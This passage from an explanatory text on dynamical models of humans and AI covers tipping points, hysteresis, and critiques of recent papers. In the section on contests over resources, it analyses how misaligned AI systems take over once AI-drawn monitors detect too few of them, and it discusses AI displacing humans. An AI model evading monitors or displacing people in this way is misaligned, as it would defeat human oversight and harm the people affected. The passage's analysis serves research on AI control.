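In a Hopf bifurcation, the equilibrium still exists but becomes unstable, and the system settles into a cycle instead. This happens in the earlier predator-prey model with Holling's feeding curve when the prey's carrying capacity passes 0.45. On a plot of predators against prey, the path spirals in to a point below this threshold and out to a closed loop above it. The loop starts small and widens as the carrying capacity rises.

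### The same change with and without a way back

The competition equations contain both a gentle threshold and a tipping point. In one example, KH = KA = 1, and b, the strength of humans' effect on AI, falls from 1.1 to 0.9 and then rises back to 1.1. At least a trace of both humans and AI is always present.

| AI's effect on humans, a | b = 1.1 | b falls to 0.9 | b returns to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
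| 0.8 | H = 1, A = 0 | H = 0.71, A = 0.36 | H = 1, A = 0 |
| 1.2 | H = 1, A = 0 | H = 0, A = 1 | H = 0, A = 1 |

In both rows, by the earlier invasion test, AI starts to spread once b falls below 1, and the bifurcation is transcritical. The rows differ in the mixed equilibrium that meets the humans-only state at b = 1. When a = 0.8, that equilibrium is stable and appears as b drops below 1. At b = 0.99, AI settles at 0.05 and humans at 0.96.

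When a = 1.2, the mixed equilibrium exists only above b = 1 and is unstable. At b = 1.1 it lies at H = 0.63 and A = 0.31, and it reaches the humans-only state as b falls to 1. Once AI starts to spread, there is no stable mixture where it would stop, so it continues until humans are gone. When few humans remain among AI, their number falls at the rate 0.2rH. This rate doesn't depend on b, so raising b cannot bring humans back. They can recover only if a falls below 1 while some humans remain.

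This is hysteresis, where reversing the change that caused a shift does not reverse the shift. It takes time to set in. Suppose AI adjusts almost instantly to the number of humans, and rH is 2% a year. After b falls to 0.9, H takes about 170 years to fall from 1 to 0.63. Humans recover if b returns to 1.1 before then, but die out if it returns later.

### Thresholds in the contest over resources

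Mohseni derives a tipping point for misaligned AI. The earlier example of punishment held the detection rate fixed, and misaligned systems died out if monitors caught more than 40% of them. Mohseni also considers monitors that come from the AI population itself, so that detection worsens as misaligned systems spread:

detection rate = q0(1 − z)

Here z is the misaligned share of the population and q0 is the detection rate when every monitor is aligned. Misaligned systems die out if z starts below

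1 − xa/(σ·q0)

and take over if it starts above. In this formula, xa is the share that aligned systems leave to humans (0.2 in the example) and σ is the fraction of resources that monitors confiscate (0.5).

| Detection rate with aligned monitors, q0 | Misaligned share at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 11% |
| 0.40 or less | 0% |

As q0 falls towards 0.4, smaller and smaller groups of misaligned systems can take over. The mathematics is the same as in the a = 1.2 row above, and the change is just as hard to reverse. Even with perfect aligned monitors, the tipping point would be 60% misaligned, so they could not rescue a population that was already 70% misaligned. Monitors with a 50% detection rate could if they came from outside the population, because that rate would not depend on z, which is why Mohseni recommends outside monitors. The result assumes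 that AI variants which keep more resources spread faster.

Lo and Zhao find a threshold on the human side. Checking which AI systems have been helpful takes effort, and people who skip it may still enjoy the help that other people's checking encourages. In the model, some humans direct their repairs to helpful systems and the rest repair systems indiscriminately. The growth advantage of those who check is

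private benefit × aligned share − cost of checking

The private benefit is the extra growth that fully aligned AI would bring only to people who check. This benefit rises as AI becomes more abundant. The aligned share depends on how many people check, because AI systems respond to the average accuracy of everyone who repairs them.

For example, suppose that failures occur in 5% of AI generations, helping uses 10% of an AI's resources, AI cannot repair itself, and people who check are always right. Selection then favours some alignment only if more than 49% of people check. If checking lowers growth by 1 percentage point per human generation and the private benefit is 4 points, the aligned share must exceed 0.25 for the benefit to outweigh the lost growth, which requires 66% of people to check. Above this critical mass, checking spreads to everyone, and below it, both checking and alignment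 die out.

If growing AI influence doubled the private benefit to 8 points, the critical mass would fall to 56%. In a society where 60% of people check, checking would therefore die out at the lower level of AI influence but spread to everyone at the higher one. Whether checking survives the transition between these levels depends on how fast AI's influence grows. In this example there is plenty of time for that growth, since selection takes about 46 human generations to reduce the share from 60% to 56%. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, the private benefit is zero and checking always dies out.

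The pace is slow because the model treats checking as an inherited trait. Lo and Zhao accept that real human responses depend on institutions and collective decisions. If people copied one another's habits instead of inheriting them, the same threshold could matter within years.

### Thresholds in human skill

Three other models concern what people can do without AI. People can lose a skill without being displaced. For example, those who can no longer navigate without a phone may be as rich and numerous as before. But losing a skill could lead to displacement if human bargaining power depends on it, as it would with the ability to repair failed AI systems.

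Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human skill H and the share of tasks D that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the model, people learn at a rate set by α when they do tasks themselves and forget at a rate set by β when they delegate. They delegate more when AI's capability K exceeds their own skill and when other people delegate. In simulations of many individuals, average skill stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues conclude that skill collapses abruptly once K passes about 0.85.

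The equations alone put the threshold at K = 1. When everyone is fully skilled and delegates nothing, a small amount of delegation grows at the rate γ(K − 1), so it dies out if K is below 1. Full delegation with no skill is stable at any K. Below K = 1 both outcomes are therefore stable, and the simulations give a threshold of 0.85 because random variation pushes people from the skilled outcome to the dependent one. Park and colleagues place the threshold where average skill falls most steeply. To measure K, they divide AI scores on four tests by expert scores. By this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025, so AI has already passed the proposed threshold of 0.85.

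Park and colleagues calibrate forgetting rates to studies of students, doctors, GPS users and pilots. Each calibration fits one parameter to one observed decline, so it cannot test the model. Their main test uses 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in these scores. However, this fit uses only the first equation, with each country's internet adoption in place of D. K does not appear in that equation, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of a threshold in AI capability.

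The comparison with rival models is also less favourable than it looks. Park and colleagues compare them by BIC, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower is better. Their model scores 521 with three parameters. Exponential decay scores 547 with 16 parameters, including a separate starting level for each of the 15 countries, and straight lines score 541 with 30. But the first equation also needs a starting score for each country. Counting these would add 15 × ln(102), or about 69, to the model's BIC and move it from first place to last.

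The fitted values also imply an implausible long-run outcome. If internet adoption stayed at 90%, the average PISA score would eventually fall to about 4 points under the first equation, compared with an OECD average of 472 in 2022.

Two of the paper's policy results depend less on the threshold. In the simulations, periodic AI failures raise skill 2.7-fold, and requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill than the baseline. The direction of both results depends only on the assumption that practice builds skill, but their size also depends on the rest of the model.

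Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, link human cognitive ability H, the quality of shared data Q and AI capability M. People hand a share u of their thinking to AI, whose output then enters the data that train later models. Leaving out constant inputs such as education and data curation, the equations are:

dH/dt = k1(1 − u) − k2·u·H

dQ/dt = k3·H − k4·u·M

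dM/dt = k5·Q − k6·u·M

Wu and colleagues report a transcritical bifurcation at a critical value of u, with mutual improvement below it and degeneration above it, but the printed equations do not have one. A transcritical bifurcation requires two equilibria that exchange stability. For any fixed u above zero, the equations are linear and have only one equilibrium, which is always stable.

The reported threshold is the point where the slope of long-run data quality changes most. If all the k's equal 1, long-run data quality is (1 − u)/u, which is 4 at u = 0.2, 1.5 at u = 0.4 and 0.67 at u = 0.6. The slope of this curve is steepest and changes fastest at the lowest u the modeller tries, so a threshold found this way depends on where the range of u begins, or on stopping the simulation before it settles. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated. It does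 support the weaker conclusion that more reliance on AI lowers all three quantities in the long run.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, divide human ability into fluid intelligence X, which is reasoning about new problems, and crystallised intelligence Y, which is accumulated knowledge. Without AI, their equations are approximately:

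dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

These settle at X = 88 and Y = 105, on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. AI changes the coefficients of X and Y along an S-shaped curve, and the change grows as AI capability rises relative to human ability. Jolakoski and colleagues find a saddle-node bifurcation when AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge (the coefficient 0.161 in the second equation). In their main example, the stable equilibrium disappears when the part of AI capability that does not depend on humans reaches 11.98, on a scale where a well-educated adult scores 100.

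That example assumes that AI at full strength would subtract 1.5 times the original coefficient, which makes it negative, so better reasoning would reduce knowledge. If AI changes only this coefficient, the saddle-node occurs only if the maximum reduction is at least 1.23 times the original value, which would also make the coefficient negative at full strength.

The same model has a Hopf bifurcation if AI makes knowledge harmful to reasoning and also weakens the force that returns fluid intelligence to its usual level. Ability then cycles every 31.5 years, with X between 9 and 43 and Y between 26 and 61. Even the peak of X is almost four standard deviations below today's average, so the cycle is better read as a mathematical possibility than a prediction. Jolakoski and colleagues call it a structural possibility and acknowledge that they varied AI's effects instead of estimating them from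 data. They also acknowledge that the model omits random variation and differences between people, and assumes that human and machine ability share a common scale.

### When speed and chance decide

A critical parameter value may not be enough to predict the outcome. In Lo and Zhao's simulated race, the human population keeps growing once the aligned share passes 0.32, but the share starts below that because there are too few humans to offer much repair.

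Only the timing of AI failures differed between runs, and 52% of runs passed 0.32 within ten human generations. With 1,000 runs, the random error in that figure is about 1.6 percentage points. If failures instead arrived at a steady average rate, every run would follow the same path, so humans would either always win or always lose.

The 52% could also change if AI behaviour took time to adjust, because humans might start to decline before alignment had caught up.

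Random shocks can also tip a system before a parameter reaches its critical value. In the competition equations with a = 1.2 and b = 1.02, the humans-only state is still stable, but it is close to the unstable mixed equilibrium at H = 0.89 and A = 0.09. A single shock that cut humans to 0.85 and raised AI to 0.10 would lead AI to displace them. At b = 1.1, humans would recover from the same shock. For a noisy system, the probability of tipping by a given date is therefore more informative than the critical value alone.

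### Early warnings and the location of a threshold

Systems recover more slowly from shocks as they approach many kinds of bifurcation. In the diverted-income example, the recovery rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 as q rises from 0.16 to 0.2475. The effects of random shocks then last longer and accumulate. If the shocks stay the same size, the variance of H is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, so it rises sixfold.

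*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses this pattern to forecast thresholds. The method measures variance as conditions change, then fits both a straight line and a curve that rises to infinity at some critical value. If the curve fits much better than the line at three successive steps, the method raises an alarm and forecasts the threshold at that critical value.

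Masuda ran the method 100 times on each of several simulated systems, with 100 measurements at each of up to 50 parameter values. The method raised an alarm before the threshold in 93% to 100% of runs, and raised none in 200 runs of two systems without a threshold. Its estimates of where the threshold lay were much less reliable. In the table, an estimate is close if its error is at most 10% of the distance between the starting value and the threshold.

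| Simulated system | Bifurcation | True threshold | Estimate, mean ± standard deviation | Close estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-harvested resource | saddle-node | 2.60 | 2.55 ± 0.09 | 91% |
| System with two stable states | saddle-node | 3.08 | 3.01 ± 0.30 | 70% |
| The same, with uneven sampling and shocks that persist | saddle-node | 3.08 | 3.69 ± 3.86 | 32% |
| Resource under steady grazing | transcritical | 1.00 | 1.00 ± 0.14 | 59% |
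| Predator and prey | Hopf | 2.60 | 2.38 ± 0.12 | 21% |

Earlier alarms also tended to come with lower estimates of the threshold, so the warnings that left the most time to act often underestimated the time remaining. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, and notes that experimental evidence for the expected rise in variance remains limited.

Such warnings would be hard to use for human population size, because there is only one human population and it changes too slowly to provide thousands of independent measurements. Skill is easier to measure. Researchers could repeatedly test how quickly people regain unaided performance after a period of using AI, and see whether recovery slows as they delegate more. Jolakoski and colleagues find this kind of slowing near the saddle-node in their model, but consider it a theoretical prediction until the model includes random variation and differences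 between people.

An early warning may also fail to show whether the change ahead is reversible. In the competition equations, a trace of AI among humans dies away at the rate rA(b − 1), which falls to zero as b approaches 1 from above. This rate does not depend on the coefficient a, so the slowdown is the same whether AI is about to settle at a low level or to replace humans permanently.

### Telling a real threshold from a built-in one

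The first check is to move the parameter in both directions, letting the model settle at each step. If the paths differ, there is more than one stable outcome. If they match, the change is reversible over the range tested, at least from those starting points. With the competition equations, the paths match at a = 0.8 and differ at a = 1.2. With the equations of Wu and colleagues, they match for every choice of the k's. A modeller who doesn't wait long enough at each step may see two paths where there is only one, because the model has not yet settled.

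A steep fall can occur without a bifurcation, so it needs a separate check. Park and colleagues report a maximum slope of 12 at K = 0.85. The smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(48(K − 0.85))) has the same maximum slope at the same point, and a model with that curve as its only equilibrium would have no tipping point. Recovery time grows without limit as the parameter approaches a saddle-node, but it need not do so near a fall that is merely steep. Measuring recovery times at several values of K would therefore be more informative than finding the steepest point.

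The modeller can also change the form of the feedback that creates the threshold. As the three feeding curves showed, equations that look almost the same can have very different bifurcations. In the model of Jolakoski and colleagues, AI's effect grows as its capability rises relative to human ability, so a loss of human ability makes the effect stronger. If the effect instead had a fixed strength between 0 and 1, the equations would be linear and the saddle-node would disappear. With the same assumed reduction of 1.5 times the coefficient, Y would settle at 105 for a strength of 0, at 54 for 0.25 and at 26 for 0.5. Knowledge would still decline a long way, but gradually. The tipping point therefore depends on the assumption that AI does more harm to learning as people become less able, which researchers could test separately.

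Mohseni's tipping point depends on how badly misaligned monitors perform, and the formula assumes they catch nothing. If they caught half as many misaligned systems as aligned monitors do, the tipping point at q0 = 0.5 would move from 20% to 40%. At that catch rate, there would be no tipping point if q0 were above 0.8, and misaligned systems would die out from any starting share.

The hysteresis in the competition equations is less sensitive to the shape of the curves. It requires that a small human population die out when AI is at its carrying capacity, which depends only on the humans' growth rate under those conditions. Bending the curves elsewhere could create a stable mixture at which AI stops spreading, but it could not help humans recover once AI had replaced them.

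Finally, the modeller can vary the strength of the noise and the length of the run. This matters most for thresholds that random variation produces, such as the 0.85. Suppose that at some value of K each person has a 1% chance per year of becoming dependent on AI, and nobody recovers. Half the population would be dependent after 69 years and 87% after 200. A modeller who stopped at 50 years would find most people still skilled and place the threshold above that K, while one who ran the model for 200 years would place the threshold below it.

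## Comparing a model with data and past cases

AI has not displaced humans, so nobody can check a model of displacement against a real outcome. Modellers can still fit the equations to data from the first years of AI, apply similar equations to a past case, or run experiments to measure individual inputs.

### A predator-prey model of China's economy

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, fitted Lotka-Volterra equations to annual Chinese data for 2016 to 2023. One version pairs AI capital with physical capital, and the other pairs it with labour. They measured AI capital by the size of the AI market, physical capital by yearly investment in fixed assets, and labour by the urban wage bill. A rise in measured labour can therefore reflect higher wages rather than more jobs.

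| | AI and physical capital | AI and labour |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the other's growth | + | + |
| The other's effect on AI's growth | − | − |
| AI capital in 2023 (billion yuan) | 214 | 214 |
| Long-run AI capital | 198 | 187 |
| The other in 2023 | 50,971 | 44,650 |
| Long-run level of the other | 51,506 | 44,021 |

AI capital is the prey in both versions, whereas AI was the predator in the earlier model of jobs. AI capital speeds up the growth of physical capital and wages, which in turn slightly slow the growth of AI capital. Both equilibria are stable, and the economy approaches them without cycling. Wang and Hu attribute this to Chinese policy, which promotes AI while protecting employment.

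Eight annual values give only seven year-to-year ratios per series, which is very few for estimating the three coefficients in each equation. All the series also rise over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, AI capital slows its own growth seven times as strongly in the first version as in the second, even though both use the same AI data.

Wang and Hu report an R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) above 0.99 for some equations and above 0.998 for others. But they fitted the ratios without a constant term, so R² measures how much better the model does than a prediction of zero. Since the ratios for physical capital are all close to 1, almost any sensible model scores well. Their equation for physical capital scores 0.9995, while assuming the same percentage growth every year would score 0.9998. As with the PISA fit, a high score is little evidence for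 a model until someone has compared it with a simpler one.

Some of the fitted values are also implausible. The equations imply that if both kinds of capital were scarce, AI capital would grow 47-fold in a year and physical investment 139-fold. In the data, AI capital never much more than doubled in a year, and physical investment never grew by more than about 6%. The growth factors are so large because each is 1 divided by the constant term, which Wang and Hu left out of the regression and then estimated from the small errors that remained.

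In their sensitivity analysis, Wang and Hu attribute 61% of the variance in the long-run wage bill to the interaction coefficient in the AI equation and 37% to AI's growth rate. Labour's own parameters have little effect. They conclude that policies such as wage floors and training may have limited influence on their own.

This result follows largely from the choice of equations. As in the earlier model of jobs, the long-run number of predators depends mainly on the prey's growth rate divided by the harm per predator, because AI barely limits its own growth. Here that ratio is 3.74/0.000081, or about 46,000, close to the fitted 44,021. Any economy whose coefficients have these signs and whose AI barely limits its own growth would give a similar result. Wang and Hu label the interaction coefficient as AI's effect on labour, but in their equations it is labour's effect on AI.

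The long-run level of AI capital is much less certain than the table suggests. If the coefficients can take any values within their published 95% confidence intervals, it ranges from zero to more than 450 billion yuan in the labour version. (This is the widest possible range, since the errors in different coefficients may be related.)

One more year of data can test the model. In 2023, AI capital was already above its long-run level in both versions, so both predict that it fell in 2024, to about 209 or 210 billion yuan, after growing every year since 2016. If it kept growing quickly, the fitted equilibria are wrong.

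Other calibrations use data even less related to the quantity they are supposed to measure. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) assumes that AI makes up 15% of China's capital because 15% of Chinese enterprises had adopted generative AI in 2023. This implies about $15 trillion of AI capital, given the capital stock of $99.6 trillion that the paper uses for 2019. Wang and Hu's figure for the same year is 94 billion yuan, about a thousand times less. The two measures differ, but the adoption rate is still a poor estimate of AI's share of capital, because a firm's buildings and machines do not all become AI capital when it adopts generative AI.

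### Easter Island

A past case can test a model's long-run predictions, provided that researchers know what happened. Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, applied a predator-prey model to the island, also called Rapa Nui, with people as predators and the forest and soil as prey. With L for the number of people and S for the stock of forest and soil, their equations with the chosen parameters are:

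dS/dt = 0.04·S(1 − S/12,000) − 0.000004·L·S

dL/dt = L(0.000016·S − 0.1)

Time is in decades. The population grows when S, the stock of forest and soil, is above 6,250 (about half its original level) and shrinks when S is below that. Forty settlers arrive around the year 400, multiply while resources are plentiful, and use up the forest and soil faster than they can regrow.

| | Model | Estimates that Brander and Taylor cite |
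|---|---|---|
| Peak population | about 10,000, some 900 years after settlement | about 10,000, around 1400 |
| Population in 1722 | 3,800 | 3,000 |
| Population in 1774 | 3,400 | 2,000 |

Brander and Taylor took this match as tentative support for their explanation of Easter Island's rise and fall. They also asked why other large Polynesian islands had not collapsed. Easter Island's palm grew unusually slowly, and raising the model's regrowth rate from 0.04 to 0.35, a rough figure for the faster-growing palms elsewhere, almost eliminates the collapse. The population then peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927. The model could also explain why Polynesians had abandoned twelve other islands before Europeans arrived. In the model, a population dies out if its island has too few resources to start with, and all but one of the twelve had relatively few.

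These comparisons across islands are a better test than the match to Easter Island, because Brander and Taylor did not choose the parameters to reproduce those cases. Easter Island's peak population of 10,000 was itself an estimate, with a range of 7,000 to 20,000. Visitors estimated the population in 1722 and 1774, but nobody recorded it before 1722.

Later evidence contradicts the collapse. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who probably lived before slave raids and smallpox devastated the population in the 1860s. Patterns in DNA reflect how many ancestors a population had at different times, and in these genomes they suggested a small population around the time of settlement, followed by steady growth.

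The researchers then simulated many possible histories and compared the resulting DNA patterns with the real ones. Histories in which a collapse left only 10–50% of the population did not fit. The fall from 10,000 to 3,800 in Brander and Taylor's model leaves 38%, which is within that range, but it takes several centuries, and the collapses the researchers simulated were sudden. A referee in the published *Peer Review File* pointed out that the finding relies on simulations instead of remains from the time of the supposed collapse.

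Evidence about farming also casts doubt on the high population peak. Science News' *New study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an ‘ecocide’* describes a survey of the island's rock gardens. The survey suggests that the gardens and other foods could have supported at most about 3,900 people, give or take 800. The article also reports an objection that the survey's estimates are substantially too low.

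The estimated date of settlement has also changed, with Moreno-Mayar and colleagues putting it at about 1250 instead of 400. If Brander and Taylor's model starts in 1250 with everything else unchanged, it gives 2,000 to 2,600 people in 1722, and the population is still growing. This result is about as close to the estimate of 3,000 as their original 3,800, but it involves no collapse. The population in 1722 therefore cannot show whether a collapse occurred.

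However, with the later start, the model predicts that more than 90% of the forest and soil would still have been intact in 1722, when the island had no large trees left. The model can reproduce the loss of the forest only by predicting a population collapse that the genomes do not show. The most likely error is the assumed link between forest loss and population collapse, since people who could live by farming and fishing from the shore did not depend on palms as predators depend on prey. The good fit showed that overusing a slow-growing resource could cause a collapse, but not that one had happened.

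### World3

World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is the best-known long-run model of this kind. It links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, growth continues until resources become scarce, then industrial output and population fall during the twenty-first century.

In 1973, researchers at the University of Sussex showed that adding steady technical progress where the model had left it out could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Suppose, for example, that a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, it runs out after 60 years. If technical progress also reduces the amount needed per unit of output by 2% a year, it lasts 90 years. If the reduction is 5% a year, total use shrinks by 1% a year and the resource never runs out.

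*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel et al., 2023) adjusted World3's parameters to match more recent data. The updated model still predicts overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. This shows that the collapse in the standard run does not depend on the original parameter values. It is weaker evidence that a collapse is coming, because the data cover a period of growth, when models with and without a later collapse can look nearly the same.

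### Are humans like horses?

Mohseni uses horses as an example of what can happen to a partner that is no longer needed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, or by almost 5% a year, as tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses had worked with machines for decades before that. Railways, for instance, created work for horses, which hauled goods from the stations across town. Someone measuring the effect of machines on horses in the nineteenth century could have concluded that the two were mutualists.

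None of the three exceptions to human decline that Korinek derives applied to horses. Horses did not own the land that fed them, people could use that land for other things, and horse labour stopped being essential. Humans differ most clearly on the first point, because they own land, companies and the machines. In Korinek's model, this protects them only as long as they keep enough of the income from scarce resources.

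The horse population fell because owners stopped breeding replacements, but humans control their own reproduction. If AI replaced human labour, incomes could therefore fall long before the population did, and a model of population size might miss the loss.

Another difference is that humans can organise, vote, strike and switch machines off. Mohseni's model includes this as the cost that humans can impose on AI if bargaining fails. For an AI that does not care about humans to leave them as well off as before, the following condition must hold:

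share of resources humans need < share of AI output that depends on humans + share of AI output that humans could destroy

Suppose humans need a quarter of all resources, and AI could produce 90% as much without them. To keep that share, humans must be able to destroy more than 15% of AI's potential output. Horses could not make such a threat. But if AI's potential output grew tenfold while the damage humans could do stayed the same, a threat to 20% of output would become a threat to 2%.

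The horse is also only one case, chosen because its numbers fell. Dogs have lost most of their work in rich countries too, yet people keep many of them because they like them. The US horse population later recovered to several million, mostly for riding and sport. Both examples support Mohseni's claim that a partner that is no longer needed can do well if the stronger side cares about it. The drawback is that the owners decide how many animals there are and how they live.

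### AI agents sharing a resource

Experiments can measure how current AI systems behave when they share a limited resource. In GovSim (2024), an early example, groups of language-model agents managed a resource such as a fishery. Most groups exhausted it, and even the best model's groups preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Those models are long out of date, but later experiments have built on the design.

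*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies five agents that make their own laws. In each round, they choose how many fish to catch, discuss laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can penalise excessive catches, transfer resources or remove an agent from the group. One setting has just enough fish for all five to survive, and another has too few. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. The experimenters could also change how willing agents were to sacrifice themselves or others.

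This could inform the penalties in a selection model. In the earlier example, misaligned systems died out because monitors imposed an average penalty of 25%, above the 20% needed to stop them. If the monitors were AI agents that approved only half of the proposed penalties, the average would be 12.5%, and misaligned systems would spread. A modeller would need to measure how often agents enforce a rule, as well as how often they detect a violation or propose a punishment. The agents' willingness to make sacrifices could be changed, so a single measured value would not apply to AI systems in general.

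Experiments can also measure restraint, but survival over a fixed number of rounds is a poor measure of it. Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 fish, and whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to a maximum of 100:

| Share of the stock each agent takes per round | Stock after 12 rounds | Rounds until fewer than 5 fish remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | never |
| 11% | 28 | 29 |
| 12% | 7 | 14 |

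A test that stopped after 12 rounds would record survival in all three cases. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) uses a more informative measure for agents that share an energy store. It records when the store falls below the level at which it refills fastest, how far and for how long. Li and colleagues note that this level is half the carrying capacity for a resource with logistic growth. *Draining the Energy Commons* also calculates whether a central planner could have sustained the store under the same conditions, which separates a failure to cooperate from a resource that was too small to begin with.

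The energy experiment also varies the weight on later service to see how it affects use of the store when nobody cooperates. This weight plays the same role as w, the weight on the next round, in the earlier model of repeated play. Experimenters could estimate w from behaviour by offering agents a larger catch now in exchange for a smaller stock later.

These experiments involve only AI agents, so they cannot show how AI would share a resource with humans. Experiments with both humans and AI agents could, especially if they varied how much the AI agents needed human help and whether the humans could punish them. But the experimenters would still decide how much each agent needs to survive and how fast the resource regrows. For a model of the real economy, those numbers have to come from other sources, such as records of how much electricity AI systems use and how much they earn from it.

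## Deciding what a model establishes: possibility, mechanism, crux or forecast

Data and experiments can test some inputs of a human-AI model, but nobody can yet check its long-run outcome. What such a model establishes therefore depends on the kind of claim its author makes, and different claims need different support:

| Claim | What it states | What it requires | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
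| Existence proof | an outcome is possible | a correct derivation from assumptions that could all hold together | treating a possible outcome as likely |
| Mechanism | a cause pushes the outcome in one direction | the same result in models that share the cause and differ elsewhere | counting near-copies of one model as separate support |
| Crux | the conclusion turns on one quantity | believable values on both sides of the threshold | missing another quantity that overrides it |
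| Forecast | an outcome has a given probability by a given date | measured inputs and a record of correct predictions | treating chosen inputs as measured ones |

### Refuting a universal claim

One counterexample refutes a claim that something never happens. Lo and Zhao's model provides a counterexample to the claim that natural selection can never favour AI systems that give up resources to help humans. In the earlier example of independent copies, selection favours an aligned share of 0.5 if AI cannot repair itself.

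Lo and Zhao also refute the opposite claim, that AI will evolve to help humans as long as it depends on them. If humans in the same example identify helpful systems correctly only 70% of the time, the favoured share is zero, even though every AI still needs human repair after a failure. This happens because self-directed systems get too much of the repair without helping humans in return.

The second example shows that AI can depend on humans without helping them, but it leaves open whether that dependence is enough to keep humans alive. In the earlier case of AI that needs humans to repair it, human numbers cannot tend to zero.

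Korinek gives another existence proof, showing that an economy can run without human customers. In Korinek's model, with the values used earlier and a machine productivity of 1.5, an economy of 1.5 machines and no humans produces 1.5 units of output, exactly what the machines need to maintain and replace themselves. This answers the argument that AI could never displace humans because an economy needs human customers. Whether such an economy would ever arise depends on how machines came to control land and energy, which the proof does not address.

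A counterexample fails if it relies on something the original claim rules out. Garvey and Fowler's proof that all competitors coexist does not refute the claim that starving populations die out, because small populations in their model cannot starve.

### Looking for the same result in several models

A result from a single model may come from one of its simplifications instead of the cause the modeler has in mind. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that share one central assumption but simplify everything else differently. This method, which he summarized as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", is called robustness analysis, and a result that appears in all of the models is called a robust theorem.

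Levins argued that no manageable model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. He preferred to give up precision, for instance by assuming only that a curve rises, without choosing a formula for it. Lo and Zhao do this with the curve for AI's influence on humans.

Levins's example of a robust theorem is that species evolve a mix of types when conditions change unpredictably from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation lasts a year, and good and bad years are equally common. One type triples in good years and falls to a tenth in bad years, and another does the reverse. Each type alone shrinks by an average of 45% per generation, since the square root of 3 × 0.1 is 0.55. A population that produces half of each type every generation grows by a factor of 1.55 each time. Levins reached the same general conclusion with two environments, a continuous range of environments,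 and a simple model of genes.

Lo and Zhao's result that AI lineages hedge against failures follows from the same growth rule, so models built sixty years earlier for other purposes support that part of their argument. Those models provide no support for the assumption that humans will repair helpful systems first.

Levins also gives the example of a fragile result that species with a higher maximum growth rate have smaller average populations. He notes that this can reverse if an outside predator also kills some of the population. For example, with a carrying capacity of 1 and a loss rate of 0.1, a population settles at 0.5 if its maximum growth rate is 0.2, and at 0.75 if the rate is 0.4.

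### The Volterra principle

The best-known robust result in ecology comes from the predator-prey equations. In the earlier version with jobs as prey and AI as predator, the average number of jobs is s/β and the average level of AI is r/α. If an energy shortage, for example, lowers both growth rates by the same amount e, average jobs rise to (s + e)/β and average AI falls to (r − e)/α. With r = 2%, s = 10% and e = 1%, average jobs rise by 10% and average AI falls by half.

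According to the Volterra principle, harming predators and prey alike shifts the balance towards the prey. Fishing harms both, which explains why predators made up a larger share of the Adriatic catch when the First World War stopped most fishing.

*The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) distinguishes three ways a result can be robust. A result has parameter robustness if it holds when the parameter values change, structural robustness if it holds when the equations change, and representational robustness if it holds in a different kind of model, such as a simulation of individual animals instead of equations. Weisberg and Reisman find that the Volterra principle is robust in all three ways.

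A structural test can also show which part of a result is robust. Suppose AI systems crowd one another, which adds the term −0.05A² to the AI equation. With units that put both averages at 1 before crowding, the energy shortage has these effects:

| | Jobs | AI | Jobs per unit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crowding, before the shortage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| No crowding, after | 1.10 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
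| Crowding, before the shortage | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Crowding, after | 1.35 | 0.50 | 2.7 |

Jobs increase relative to AI in both versions, but with crowding there are 10% fewer jobs. An adviser who used the Volterra principle to promise more jobs would be assuming there is no crowding. The adviser would also need evidence that jobs are the prey, since AI capital was the prey in the equations Wang and Hu fitted to Chinese data.

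### When agreement proves little

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) objects that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If researchers knew that one of the models was true, a prediction shared by all the models would have to be true. But researchers usually know that every model is false in some respect, so the models may agree because of a false assumption they share.

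The competition equations show how this can happen. With a = b = 0.5 and both carrying capacities at 1, humans settle at 0.67. They settle at the same level if a logarithm replaces the straight-line crowding term, so that human growth becomes rH·H·ln(1/(H + aA)) and AI growth changes in the same way. A simulation of many individuals following the same rules would give about the same answer. All three versions would be wrong if AI's carrying capacity rose to 2.5, because AI would then exclude humans. Their agreement shows that the formula for crowding does not matter here, but it is not evidence that carrying capacities stay fixed, because all three versions assume that.

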